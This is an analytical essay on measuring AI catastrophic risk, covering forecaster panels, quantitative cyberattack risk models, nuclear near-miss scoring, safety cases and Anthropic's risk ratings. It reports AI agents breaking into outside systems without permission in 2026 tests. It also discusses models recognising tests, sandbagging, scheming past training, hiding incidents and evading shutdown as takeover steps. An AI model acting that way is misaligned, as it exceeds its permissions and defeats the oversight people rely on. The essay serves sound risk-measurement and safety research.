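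At the start of the project, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. Eight weeks later the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they had changed their estimates. Year-to-year comparisons call for caution because the same group's median can fall five points in two months without anyone finding that AI has become safer.

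The participants also looked for questions that would settle their disagreement by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 points.

Part of the reason is logical. Forecasters can't consistently expect new evidence to move their own estimates in a particular direction (the martingale property), so each side could expect the gap to close only if it thought the evidence would persuade the other side. And if some question were sure to bring the two groups together, they would already disagree less. The low figure shows only that neither side expected the evidence to persuade the other, not that it will persuade no one.

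The groups were much closer on the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans around 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this around 2450. A measure based only on risk by 2100 would therefore largely reflect how soon people expect trouble.

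Both groups also said that seeing whether their peers changed their minds would be highly informative. Learning from other people's judgement is sensible, but if everyone on a panel does it, a small shift in opinion can spread without any new evidence about AI.

### The case against using these probabilities in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these estimates are worse than useless to governments because they mislead. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence. In their view, people debating AI no longer do this, and "probabilities carry no authority by themselves". People are used to probabilities that come from a sound method, so a guess seems more reliable when stated as a number than in words.

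The usual methods fail here because there are no past AI takeovers to count and no accepted theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government can't legitimately restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, because it has to justify its restrictions to the public. Someone who gives odds on a horse race has no such duty, since others can ignore the odds. The adversarial collaboration supports this argument. After weeks of careful work, the estimates of intelligent, well-informed people still differed by a factor of more than 150, and each side understood the other's reasons and rejected them.

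One reply is that stating numbers helps people find out where they disagree. Karger makes this argument in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, saying that policy debates are harder without reference probabilities, even if the forecasters turn out to be wrong. The collaboration also supports this argument, because without numbers and dates the participants might never have noticed that they nearly agreed about the next thousand years.

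A stronger reply is that people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the probability. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. When Hadshar and the institute asked superforecasters and experts in the tournament how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. A government could justify modest precautions, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents, to people with estimates at either end of the range.

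Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that 0.12% is no better founded than 20%, and that almost any expense looks worthwhile if a small invented number is multiplied by the whole of humanity. This seems right for expensive or coercive measures. A ban on training large models needs a justification that the public can examine, and a panel's median estimate does not provide one. Requiring such a justification for cheap precautions seems too strict, because governments regularly prepare for dangers whose probability nobody can calculate.

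The objection is hardest to answer when a government uses risk estimates to track progress, because that requires far more accuracy than deciding whether to act.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could cheaply forecast every question every day. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares their accuracy with that of a group of superforecasters who took part in 2024. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that group by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

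Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of those who expected an early AI win doubted it would mean much. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the reasons are sensible. Many of the questions are about weather, sport and financial markets, where access to data matters more than judgement. The humans answered different questions from those AI systems now face, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. And because new systems enter every two weeks, one might eventually win by luck. In February 2026 the superforecasters still led overall, and the longer-range questions that need more judgement hadn't resolved.

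Even a clear win on such questions wouldn't show that an AI system could judge the chance of extinction. Among the people in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy didn't predict long-term views, and there is no obvious reason to expect otherwise for machines. A language model's training data also includes many human estimates of AI risk. An answer of 5% may repeat the most common one, in which case asking the model a thousand times would only measure that tendency more precisely. The company that made the model may also have a commercial interest in a low figure.

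An unchanged AI model would still have an advantage over any human panel. Researchers could give one copy the evidence available last year and another this year's, and ask both the same question. Neither copy would remember an earlier answer or drop out of the study, and any difference beyond random variation would come from the evidence. To check whether the model was reasoning from the evidence or repeating human estimates, they could first test it on invented technologies with made-up safety records, for which no such estimates exist.

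## Risk models and near misses as faster signals

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time to learn from it, but people can measure AI capabilities and smaller events that might lead to extinction. They can test whether an AI model writes working malware, or record how often AI agents break into computers without permission. Engineers in other dangerous industries use evidence like this to build risk models, which calculate the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the steps leading to it. They also use it to work out how close each near miss came to becoming an accident.

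### How a risk model works

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 ransomware attacks a year, in which they lock up a company's data and demand payment. They have to get into the company's network (10%), spread to its important machines (50%) and lock the data before anyone stops them (60%). Each percentage assumes that the previous step has worked, so the chance of success is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%. If a successful attack costs $500,000, then

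expected damage per year = groups × attempts × chance of success × damage per success

which comes to 100 × 20 × 0.03 × $500,000, or $30 million.

Now a new AI model turns out to be good at finding weak points in networks, and experts raise their estimate of the chance of getting in from 10% to 15%. The estimated chance of success rises to 4.5% and the expected damage to $45 million. An analyst can redo this calculation in minutes, and anyone who disagrees with the result can point to the number they would change.

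Some steps can be completed in more than one way. If attackers have two independent ways into the network, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Large risk models combine many such steps.

### From benchmark scores to expected damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, set out a way to do this for AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025). An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had reported that no cybersecurity benchmark linked its scores to concrete threats, such as whether an AI model could run a ransomware attack by itself.

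Murray and colleagues first combined types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios. They then looked for ones that were plausible, had happened before and where AI could help, and chose nine, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to leading states spying on each other. Each scenario has the same four factors as the example above, and they split the chance of success into as many as 14 steps from a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.

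Next they used records of past attacks to estimate the damage without AI, and had a specialist review each scenario. They also tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three.

To account for AI, they picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts to imagine that a given task was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate each factor for attackers using that model. An expert might put the chance of getting into a network at 11% if AI can solve only the easiest task and 25% if it can solve the hardest. When a new AI model solves the fourth task, the analyst recalculates the risk using the experts' estimates for that task, without consulting them again.

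Collecting those answers is slow. The researchers approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Every estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and answered again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented security experts, and one human expert checked for implausible results.

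A computer program turns the ranges into a spread of possible damage. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. For factors such as the number of criminal groups, the average of a range is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the most likely number of groups is 100 and the range runs from 50 to 450, the average is 150. So if an expert becomes less sure and extends the top of the range, the expected damage rises even if their best guess stays the same.

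### What the cyberattack models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that in seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher if attackers had the best AI of autumn 2025 than if they had none. The largest increase was for amateurs sending fraudulent emails. At the time, the leading AI systems could solve 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% of those on BountyBench. The estimates were higher still for an AI model that could solve every task.

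In the remaining two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by leading states, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of that quality might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the apparent fall came from how they expressed their uncertainty. They gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than they did for attacks without AI, which by itself lowers the average.

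Human and simulated experts both answered the questions about small-business ransomware. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to add far more to the total risk, in some cases over ten times as much. They also made mistakes, such as one expert's value for attackers with AI, which was a third of the value without it.

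Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The finding that AI helps most kinds of attacker is believable because it holds whether the humans or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. The size of the increase is still unknown.

The approach has two advantages over asking people for the probability of doom. Its estimates can be updated as soon as somebody tests a new AI model, whereas AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its last survey. It also makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. One scenario implies that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks that both lock and steal data will rise by enough that security companies should notice. If they see no such rise, at least one number in the risk model is wrong.

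### What the models leave out

The published models would be a poor measure of differential progress, because most protective work doesn't change their estimates. Murray and colleagues model in detail how attackers use AI but not how defenders respond, because they think attackers will probably adopt it faster. An AI model that finds security flaws can help a company fix them as well as help a criminal exploit them, but a higher benchmark score is counted only as help to the criminal. The researchers also assume that attackers can use all of an AI model's capabilities, because people keep finding ways around developers' safeguards.

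As a remedy, they suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. In the ransomware example, AI raised the expected damage from $30 million to $45 million. If safeguards kept half of the groups from using it, the expected damage would be $37.5 million. An analyst could then track the effect of better safeguards from year to year. Defenders' use of AI would need similar treatment, perhaps with a benchmark for how quickly it helps companies repair flaws.

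Missing scenarios are a bigger problem for catastrophes than for crime. Murray and colleagues favoured kinds of attack that have happened before, and accept that this leaves out new ones, such as AI agents attacking self-driving cars with self-spreading programs. They consider this defensible for the next 12 months. But an AI takeover has never happened, and the total leaves out any route to it that nobody thought of. Engineers sometimes include a term for unknown causes, but here the researchers set it to zero for simplicity.

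Steps can also depend on each other in ways that a simple product misses. In the example, easier attacks would probably attract more criminals. If the number of groups and the chance of getting in both rose by half, the damage would be $67.5 million instead of $45 million. An error can also affect every scenario at once. If testers fail to bring out what an AI model can do, or the model deliberately performs badly, all the estimates will be too low.

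Joe Carlsmith, who reached his 2021 estimate by multiplying the probabilities of several premises, has warned that adding premises can push the product down. Someone unwilling to give any step more than 80% will get at most 41% for a story with four steps, and at most 17% if they divide the same story into eight. Forecasters can avoid this by estimating how likely each step is once all the earlier ones have happened, and accepting that the answer may be close to 100%. For tracking risk over time, the number of steps should also stay fixed, because adding detail to the model can lower the estimate even when the risk hasn't changed.

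The benchmarks will also stop being useful once AI can solve every task, because the score and the estimated risk will stop rising, however much more capable the next model is. Researchers then have to choose harder tasks and ask the experts again, which breaks the series of risk estimates.

### How the nuclear regulator scores near misses

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been estimating for decades how close faults at power plants came to disaster. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a review committee recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse such events, which it calls precursors. The NRC set up the programme in response to a 1979 accident that damaged a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

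Nuclear plants must report certain faults and shutdowns, and in recent years they have filed 100 to 200 reports a year. A contractor screens out about 85% of them as unimportant. For the rest, analysts adjust a risk model of the particular plant to match what happened, then recalculate the probability of core damage in one of two ways.

If an event could have started an accident, such as the loss of a plant's outside power supply, analysts treat it as certain. They then calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is how likely core damage was from that point, given the equipment that had already failed and the chance that the rest would fail too.

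If a safety device at a nuclear plant was broken but nothing happened that required it, analysts calculate how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a plant normally has a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage per year, and 3 in 100,000 without one of its emergency generators. The yearly risk is then 2 in 100,000 higher without the generator. If the generator is out of order for 94 days, or 0.26 of a year, the added risk is roughly 2 in 100,000 × 0.26, or 5 in a million.

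A broken device counts as a precursor if it adds at least one in a million to the chance of core damage. For events that could start an accident, the threshold is the same or higher, depending on the plant. When a transformer caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in 2024, analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million. The fire didn't count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold for such events was 18 in a million. Precursors of one in a thousand or more are called "significant". The last was in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where inspectors found a damaged reactor lid and other faults. The NRC put the risk of core damage from these faults at 6 in a thousand.

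### Totals and trends

The NRC received 165 reports for 2024, analysed 24 events and found nine precursors among them, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). An inspection found a tenth that no plant had described in such a report. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began, compared with 138 for 2009 to 2018 (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report*, 2019).

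A simple count of precursors gives a near-disaster the same weight as a much less serious event. The NRC therefore also publishes an index that adds up the probabilities from all precursors in a year and averages them across plants. Two events account for about 65% of the total risk from the 74 precursors, so the index depends heavily on a few severe ones.

Neither the rate of precursors nor the index showed a statistically significant trend between 2015 and 2024. The NRC takes the absence of a rise as a sign that plants and inspectors are controlling the risk. That may be true, but a moderate worsening would be hard to detect, because with an average of 7.4 precursors a year, chance alone could produce an annual count anywhere from about two to thirteen.

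The trend shows whether known kinds of fault are becoming more common or coming closer to causing core damage. It is little help in judging kinds of accident that the plant models leave out, and the models change. Analysts have included earthquakes when scoring all faulty equipment since 2018, and high winds since 2020, so the same broken pump may now get a higher score than it used to.

The programme reports its results fairly quickly. The results for 2024 came out in April 2025, and the NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June.

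### The 2026 incidents as candidate precursors

Several incidents at AI developers in 2026 might belong on a similar list. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

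In all of these, AI systems entered computers without permission, which is an early step in many stories about losing control of AI. Paul Christiano argued that the OpenAI episode closely resembled the start of an attempted takeover, which is a reason to treat it as a precursor. To score it as the NRC would, an analyst would take the break-in as certain and estimate how likely the remaining steps were.

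| Step, if all the earlier ones have happened | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| The agents copy themselves beyond their developer's reach | 5% | 20% |
| People fail to shut the copies down | 10% | 30% |
| The copies go on to cause a catastrophe | 0.1% | 5% |
| **Probability of catastrophe** | **5 in a million** | **3 in a thousand** |

The numbers are invented, but two sensible people could easily differ this much after reading the same investigation. On the NRC's scale, the first analyst would record an ordinary precursor and the second a significant one. Nuclear analysts avoid the largest disagreements because they know how a reactor core overheats, and because pumps and generators fail often enough that their reliability can be measured. However, there is no agreed model of how an AI break-in could lead to the death of a tenth of humanity.

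Unlike a generator, an AI system may also behave differently when it detects a test, and it may hide an incident from the people who are supposed to report it.

### Why a count can mislead

The number of incidents can rise because people are using AI more, even if AI hasn't become more dangerous. Suppose agents cause 10 incidents in a million hours of work one year, and 30 in ten million hours the next. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen by 70%. The rate is the better guide to whether safety is improving, but the count is closer to the total danger, because every incident adds to that danger however many hours the agents work.

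Better reporting has a similar effect. If developers notice 5 of 20 incidents one year and 9 of 12 the next, the recorded number rises even though the actual number falls by 40%. An auditor could estimate the share that developers miss by staging harmless incidents and counting how many they report, much as Murray and colleagues planted false probabilities to test their reviewer.

An incident can also reduce future risk. Developers who discover that their test systems leak will presumably repair them, and competitors may check their own. The NRC's scores describe the danger on the day of the event and don't fall when the plant fixes the fault. That is right for measuring how close an accident came, but anyone estimating the current risk has to account for the repairs separately. AI could be more dangerous after a year with no incidents and no repairs than after a year with five incidents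 and thorough repairs.

Finally, Murray and colleagues judged in December 2025 that reports of AI incidents were too scarce for reliable statistics, and a handful more hardly changes that. If incidents happen independently, one year would need about 23 of them before a halving the next year could be clearly distinguished from chance. Collecting enough incidents that do great harm would take far longer, since LEAP's experts thought even one by 2050 was only somewhat more likely than not.

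### What a usable series would need

The best simple denominator is probably the number of hours that AI agents spend working with access to the internet or to other people's systems. Developers could include it in the risk reports that some already publish. An hour of work by a highly capable agent with broad permissions is more dangerous than an hour of customer service, so both the hours and the incidents should be broken down by how capable the AI is, what it has permission to do, and whether it is being tested, used inside the company or used by the public.

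The reporting rule matters just as much. A workable one might have these parts:

- All developers of advanced AI have to report, and their internal tests count. A rule for released products alone would have missed the summer's incidents.
- An incident is any case in which an AI system enters a computer, uses an account or spends money without permission, or evades monitoring or shutdown, whether or not it does damage.
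- Each episode is one incident, however many agents take part. Otherwise the Hugging Face break-in could count as one or as 700.
- Incidents go under the date they happened. Filed by date of disclosure, Anthropic's first three would all appear in July, although the earliest was in April.
- An independent body scores the incidents, and rescores the old ones whenever it changes its model.

The last part follows the NRC's example to some extent. In 1998 its commissioners insisted that the people who analyse events stay independent of those who license plants. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page also links to a public database of every precursor since the programme began, so outsiders can check the trends.

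A record like this could correct the early steps of a risk model even if people disagreed about the later ones. If a model assumes that agents break out of one test in 10,000 and developers report one in 1,000, the estimate for that step is ten times too low, and so is everything calculated from it. Until an AI system had copied itself across the internet, the record would provide no evidence about whether people could shut such a system down.

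## The strength of safety arguments as a measure of risk

Before releasing a new AI system, a developer has to argue from the evidence it already has that people could shut the system down, rather than wait for an incident to test this. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. If AI developers wrote a safety case for every system and someone graded how convincing each one was, the grades might show whether safety was keeping up with capabilities.

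*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI, lists four parts of a safety case: an argument, the evidence for it, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, that the system is safe enough. Showing that developers used the best available tests doesn't meet it, since they could do that and still release something dangerous. Measuring progress by risk likewise judges the whole field by its outcome.

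### A small safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through part of a safety case about cyberattacks, using a template by Goemans and colleagues. The top claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two sub-claims support it:

- The system would not help attackers with familiar kinds of attack in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
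- The system poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

Testers can't check for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the claim about new attacks depends partly on how quickly the developer can respond. The developer says it could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Its evidence might be a drill in which staff did so.

A defeater is a reason why part of the argument might fail. For example, the company might not follow its emergency procedure in a real crisis because a shutdown would cost it money. The successful drill would then prove little. In Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues used, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim above it. One unresolved doubt about the drill therefore leaves the top claim unsupported, even if the test results are reassuring.

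Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely the template's defeaters were to hold. They had an AI model play a panel of experts and averaged the results of ten runs. Some of the estimates were:

| Reason the argument might fail | Probability |
|---|---|
| New cyber risks outpace the developer's monitoring | 71% |
| Victims keep serious attacks secret | 69% |
| Combined test scores miss what the system can really do | 68% |
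| The developer has a reason to avoid a shutdown | 67% |
| The system schemes and gets around the extra training that testers give it | 19% |

These figures are for a bare template, and Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the case to remove or reduce most of the doubts. The ten runs agreed closely, so the AI panel was consistent, but it could still have been wrong.

### Why the argument has to change as AI improves

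The sub-claim about familiar attacks is an inability argument, which is an argument that the system is safe because it can't do serious harm, even with its safeguards off. Inability arguments are the easiest kind to check, but they weaken as capabilities grow. Once a system could do serious harm, its developer needs to argue that safeguards would stop the harm (a control argument) or that the system's own dispositions make it trustworthy (an alignment argument). *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) traces these three categories to two papers from 2024, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Balesni and colleagues.

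According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute has built directly on the framework by Clymer and colleagues. The paper argues that AI developers should return to the established methods of fields such as aerospace, where engineers normally list the hazards first and then argue that they have dealt with each one. A developer that starts by choosing a type of argument may show convincingly that its system can't scheme but overlook hazards that don't involve scheming.

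The shift away from inability arguments makes it possible to track whether assurance is keeping up. In a simplified model, the risk from one system is

risk = chance it is able to do great harm × chance it tries × chance safeguards fail

where each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 2%, 10% and 50% for this year's system. The risk is 0.1%. The next system is much more capable, and the chance that it could do great harm is 40%. Its developer works hard on training and safeguards, and halves both of the other chances, to 5% and 25%. The risk is now 0.5%, five times higher than before. To hold it at 0.1%, the developer would have had to make the combined protection from training and safeguards twenty times stronger instead of four times.

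Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how far one developer has moved from inability arguments. The part on misalignment has eight main claims. One is still about inability, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several are about the models' dispositions, including a claim that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Others are about safeguards, which Anthropic considers "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in some circumstances, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if a model were pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing.

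For the worst kind of misalignment, Anthropic relies mainly on the claim that its models don't have it. Balesni and colleagues declined to use this kind of argument, an alignment argument, and assumed instead that the AI was misaligned. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's concern that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. If they do, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, and so weak support for an alignment argument.

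Inability arguments can also weaken because the tests are too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic kept its rating for the risks of automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

### Ways to grade an argument

Counting the open defeaters is the simplest way to grade a safety case, but it rewards developers who stop looking for them early. A team that searches for a week will have a shorter list than one that searches for a year. The count also gives a small gap in the records the same weight as a fatal flaw. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how likely they are to hold, how much they would damage the top claim, and how much effort they would take to resolve.

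It is unclear whether answering a doubt about a safety argument should only restore people's earlier confidence or raise it further. Higher confidence seems right if people searched seriously for flaws, because an argument that has survived a hundred challenges has passed a test that an unchallenged one hasn't.

Another way to measure the strength of a safety argument is to ask reviewers how confident they are in its top claim. This confidence is different from the risk that the developer claims. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the confidence people should have in a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are wrong one time in twenty. The forecast is "sunny", and the confidence in it is 95%. A developer can raise reviewers' confidence just by claiming less, for instance by replacing "no cyber risk" with "at most a 2% chance of losses above a billion dollars". Confidence ratings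 can therefore show a trend over time only if the claim stays the same.

The most ambitious approach puts a probability on every part of the argument and combines them. Barrett and colleagues tried two methods on a fragment of the cyberattack case with seven components, all of which have to hold:

product: c₁ × c₂ × … × c₇

sum of doubts: 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇)

Here c is the confidence in a component and d = 1 − c is the doubt about it. With either method, 95% confidence in the overall claim required about 99.3% confidence in each component. They thought this would be very hard to achieve, particularly for components that involve predictions. A full safety case has many more components. With seventy, the product method would require about 99.93% confidence in each.

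Multiplying the confidences and adding up the doubts give similar answers only when every doubt is tiny. If a reviewer has 90% confidence in each of the seven components, multiplying gives an overall confidence of 48% and adding up the doubts gives 30%. Multiplying is correct if the components fail independently. Adding up the doubts gives the lowest confidence consistent with the reviewer's judgements, however the failures are related. If all seven components would fail together or not at all, the right answer is 90%. The same seven judgements can therefore support any overall confidence from 30% to 90%, depending on how the failures are related, which is hard to check.

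Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might help. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and a test would catch it 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance falls to 2.2%. A second, equally good test that makes independent mistakes would lower it to about 0.4%. But if a model with such a goal passes the first test because it recognises tests, it may pass the second for the same reason, in which case the chance would stay at 2.2%.

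Anthropic's claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training it used and an assessment of the finished models. Anthropic considers the supporting conclusions "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" to be wrong, and combines them to reach "very unlikely". Combining them adds less confidence if a flaw in one line of evidence would also affect the others.

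For now, attaching numbers to an argument seems most useful for finding its weak points. Barrett and colleagues, who reached much the same view, found credible numbers very difficult to get but thought that trying to get them led to better safety cases.

### When the argument itself is wrong

In the years before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva, some people worried that its particle collisions might destroy the Earth. Physicists calculated that the chance was negligible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a calculation gives the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall risk is

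P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

- X means that the catastrophe happens.
- A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A that it isn't.
- P(X|A) is the risk that the experts report.
- P(X|¬A) is the risk if their argument is flawed.

A safety case might put the risk of catastrophe at 0.01%. Its reviewers might think there is a 2% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk would be 5%. The total risk would then be 0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the stated figure. More than nine-tenths of that total comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

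| Change to the example | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.11% |
| The developer lowers the stated risk from 0.01% to 0.001% | 0.10% |
| Better review halves the chance that the argument is unsound, to 1% | 0.06% |
| A more capable system doubles the risk if the argument is unsound, to 10% | 0.21% |

A tenfold cut in the stated risk barely changes the total risk, while better review of the argument nearly halves it. When the system becomes more capable, the total risk nearly doubles, even though the stated risk and the chance that the argument is sound stay the same. Mistakes about a more capable system can do more damage, so safety arguments have to become more reliable to keep the total risk from rising.

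The formula also shows that 95% confidence in a safety argument gives little assurance when the danger is a catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and the risk would then be 5%, the total risk is at least 0.25%, however low the developer's own estimate is.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments are flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals. That is a lower limit, because many flawed papers never lead to a retraction. In one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. To make the chance of a flaw easier to estimate, they split soundness into three parts, an adequate theory, an adequate model based on it and correct calculations:

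P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculations)

Physicists at least had a well-tested theory. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own view, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A 2% chance that an AI safety argument is unsound therefore seems too low. If the chance were 20%, the total risk in the example would be about 1%, a hundred times the stated figure.

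One objection is that an error could go either way, so the real risk might be lower than the experts calculated. Ord and colleagues answer that when the stated risk is extremely low, nearly every other possible value is higher. This answer works for a stated risk of 0.01% but wouldn't work for a safety case that put the risk at 10%. Another objection is that no argument could ever be good enough, because some chance of error always remains. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong, and that a small enough remaining chance of error may be acceptable.

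Lawyers have also taken up this point. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be confident enough in an argument to justify a probability that small.

### Anthropic's ratings

Since 2025, Anthropic has published ratings of the risk from its models. At first it rated "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

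| When | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
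| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor, Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

Anthropic based its rating for Opus 5 on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had already rated "very low". In the *System Card* (2026), it reasoned that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Three weeks later, in the *Risk Report*, Anthropic assessed more capable models and raised the rating for misalignment to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) gives the year's cybersecurity incidents as the reason. The decision was close, since Anthropic also wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

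The ratings suggest that the risk from Anthropic's models rose as they became more capable. Zvi drew this conclusion in May. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, he argues that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, and that people wrongly take the absence of a disaster as a sign that the risk is falling. Anthropic's comparisons between models support him more than its grades do. The grade stayed at "very low" from 2025 to July 2026, but Anthropic added comments saying that the risk was higher than before. If "very low" covered 0.01% to 1%, the risk could have risen a hundredfold without a change of grade.

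The increase in August partly reflected a change in what Anthropic knew. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found one of the incidents, from January 2026, only in August because its first search had missed the records. The incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so it had already happened when Anthropic rated that model in February. Had Anthropic known about it then, the February rating might have been higher and the rise smaller. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that Anthropic also revised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in one of its automated filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

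The categories and thresholds have changed as well. The relevant section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was about "sabotage". In August it was about "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. In May, Anthropic (2026) rated the catastrophic risks from deploying Opus 4.8 "low" and its alignment risk "very low" in the same document. Charting the first grade instead of the second would show a rise three months early.

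Anthropic could make the series more useful by re-rating one old model in every report, using the current definitions and evidence. If Opus 4.6 stayed at "very low" under the standard that gave a newer model "low", readers would know that the rating rose because of the newer model.

### What outside reviewers have found

Developers who write safety cases for their own systems want to conclude that the systems are safe. Barrett and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and warn that it could lead a developer to test for a dangerous ability with tasks that are unlikely to reveal it. If a release depends on a good grade, the developer has a further reason to make the argument look strong, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

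Their remedy resembles a trial. Developers should argue that the system is safe, as a defence lawyer argues for the accused, while other people, first inside the company and then outside it, look for flaws as a prosecutor would. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launches. Someone involved in challenging that safety case said the reviewers found the risk partly because they were not biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

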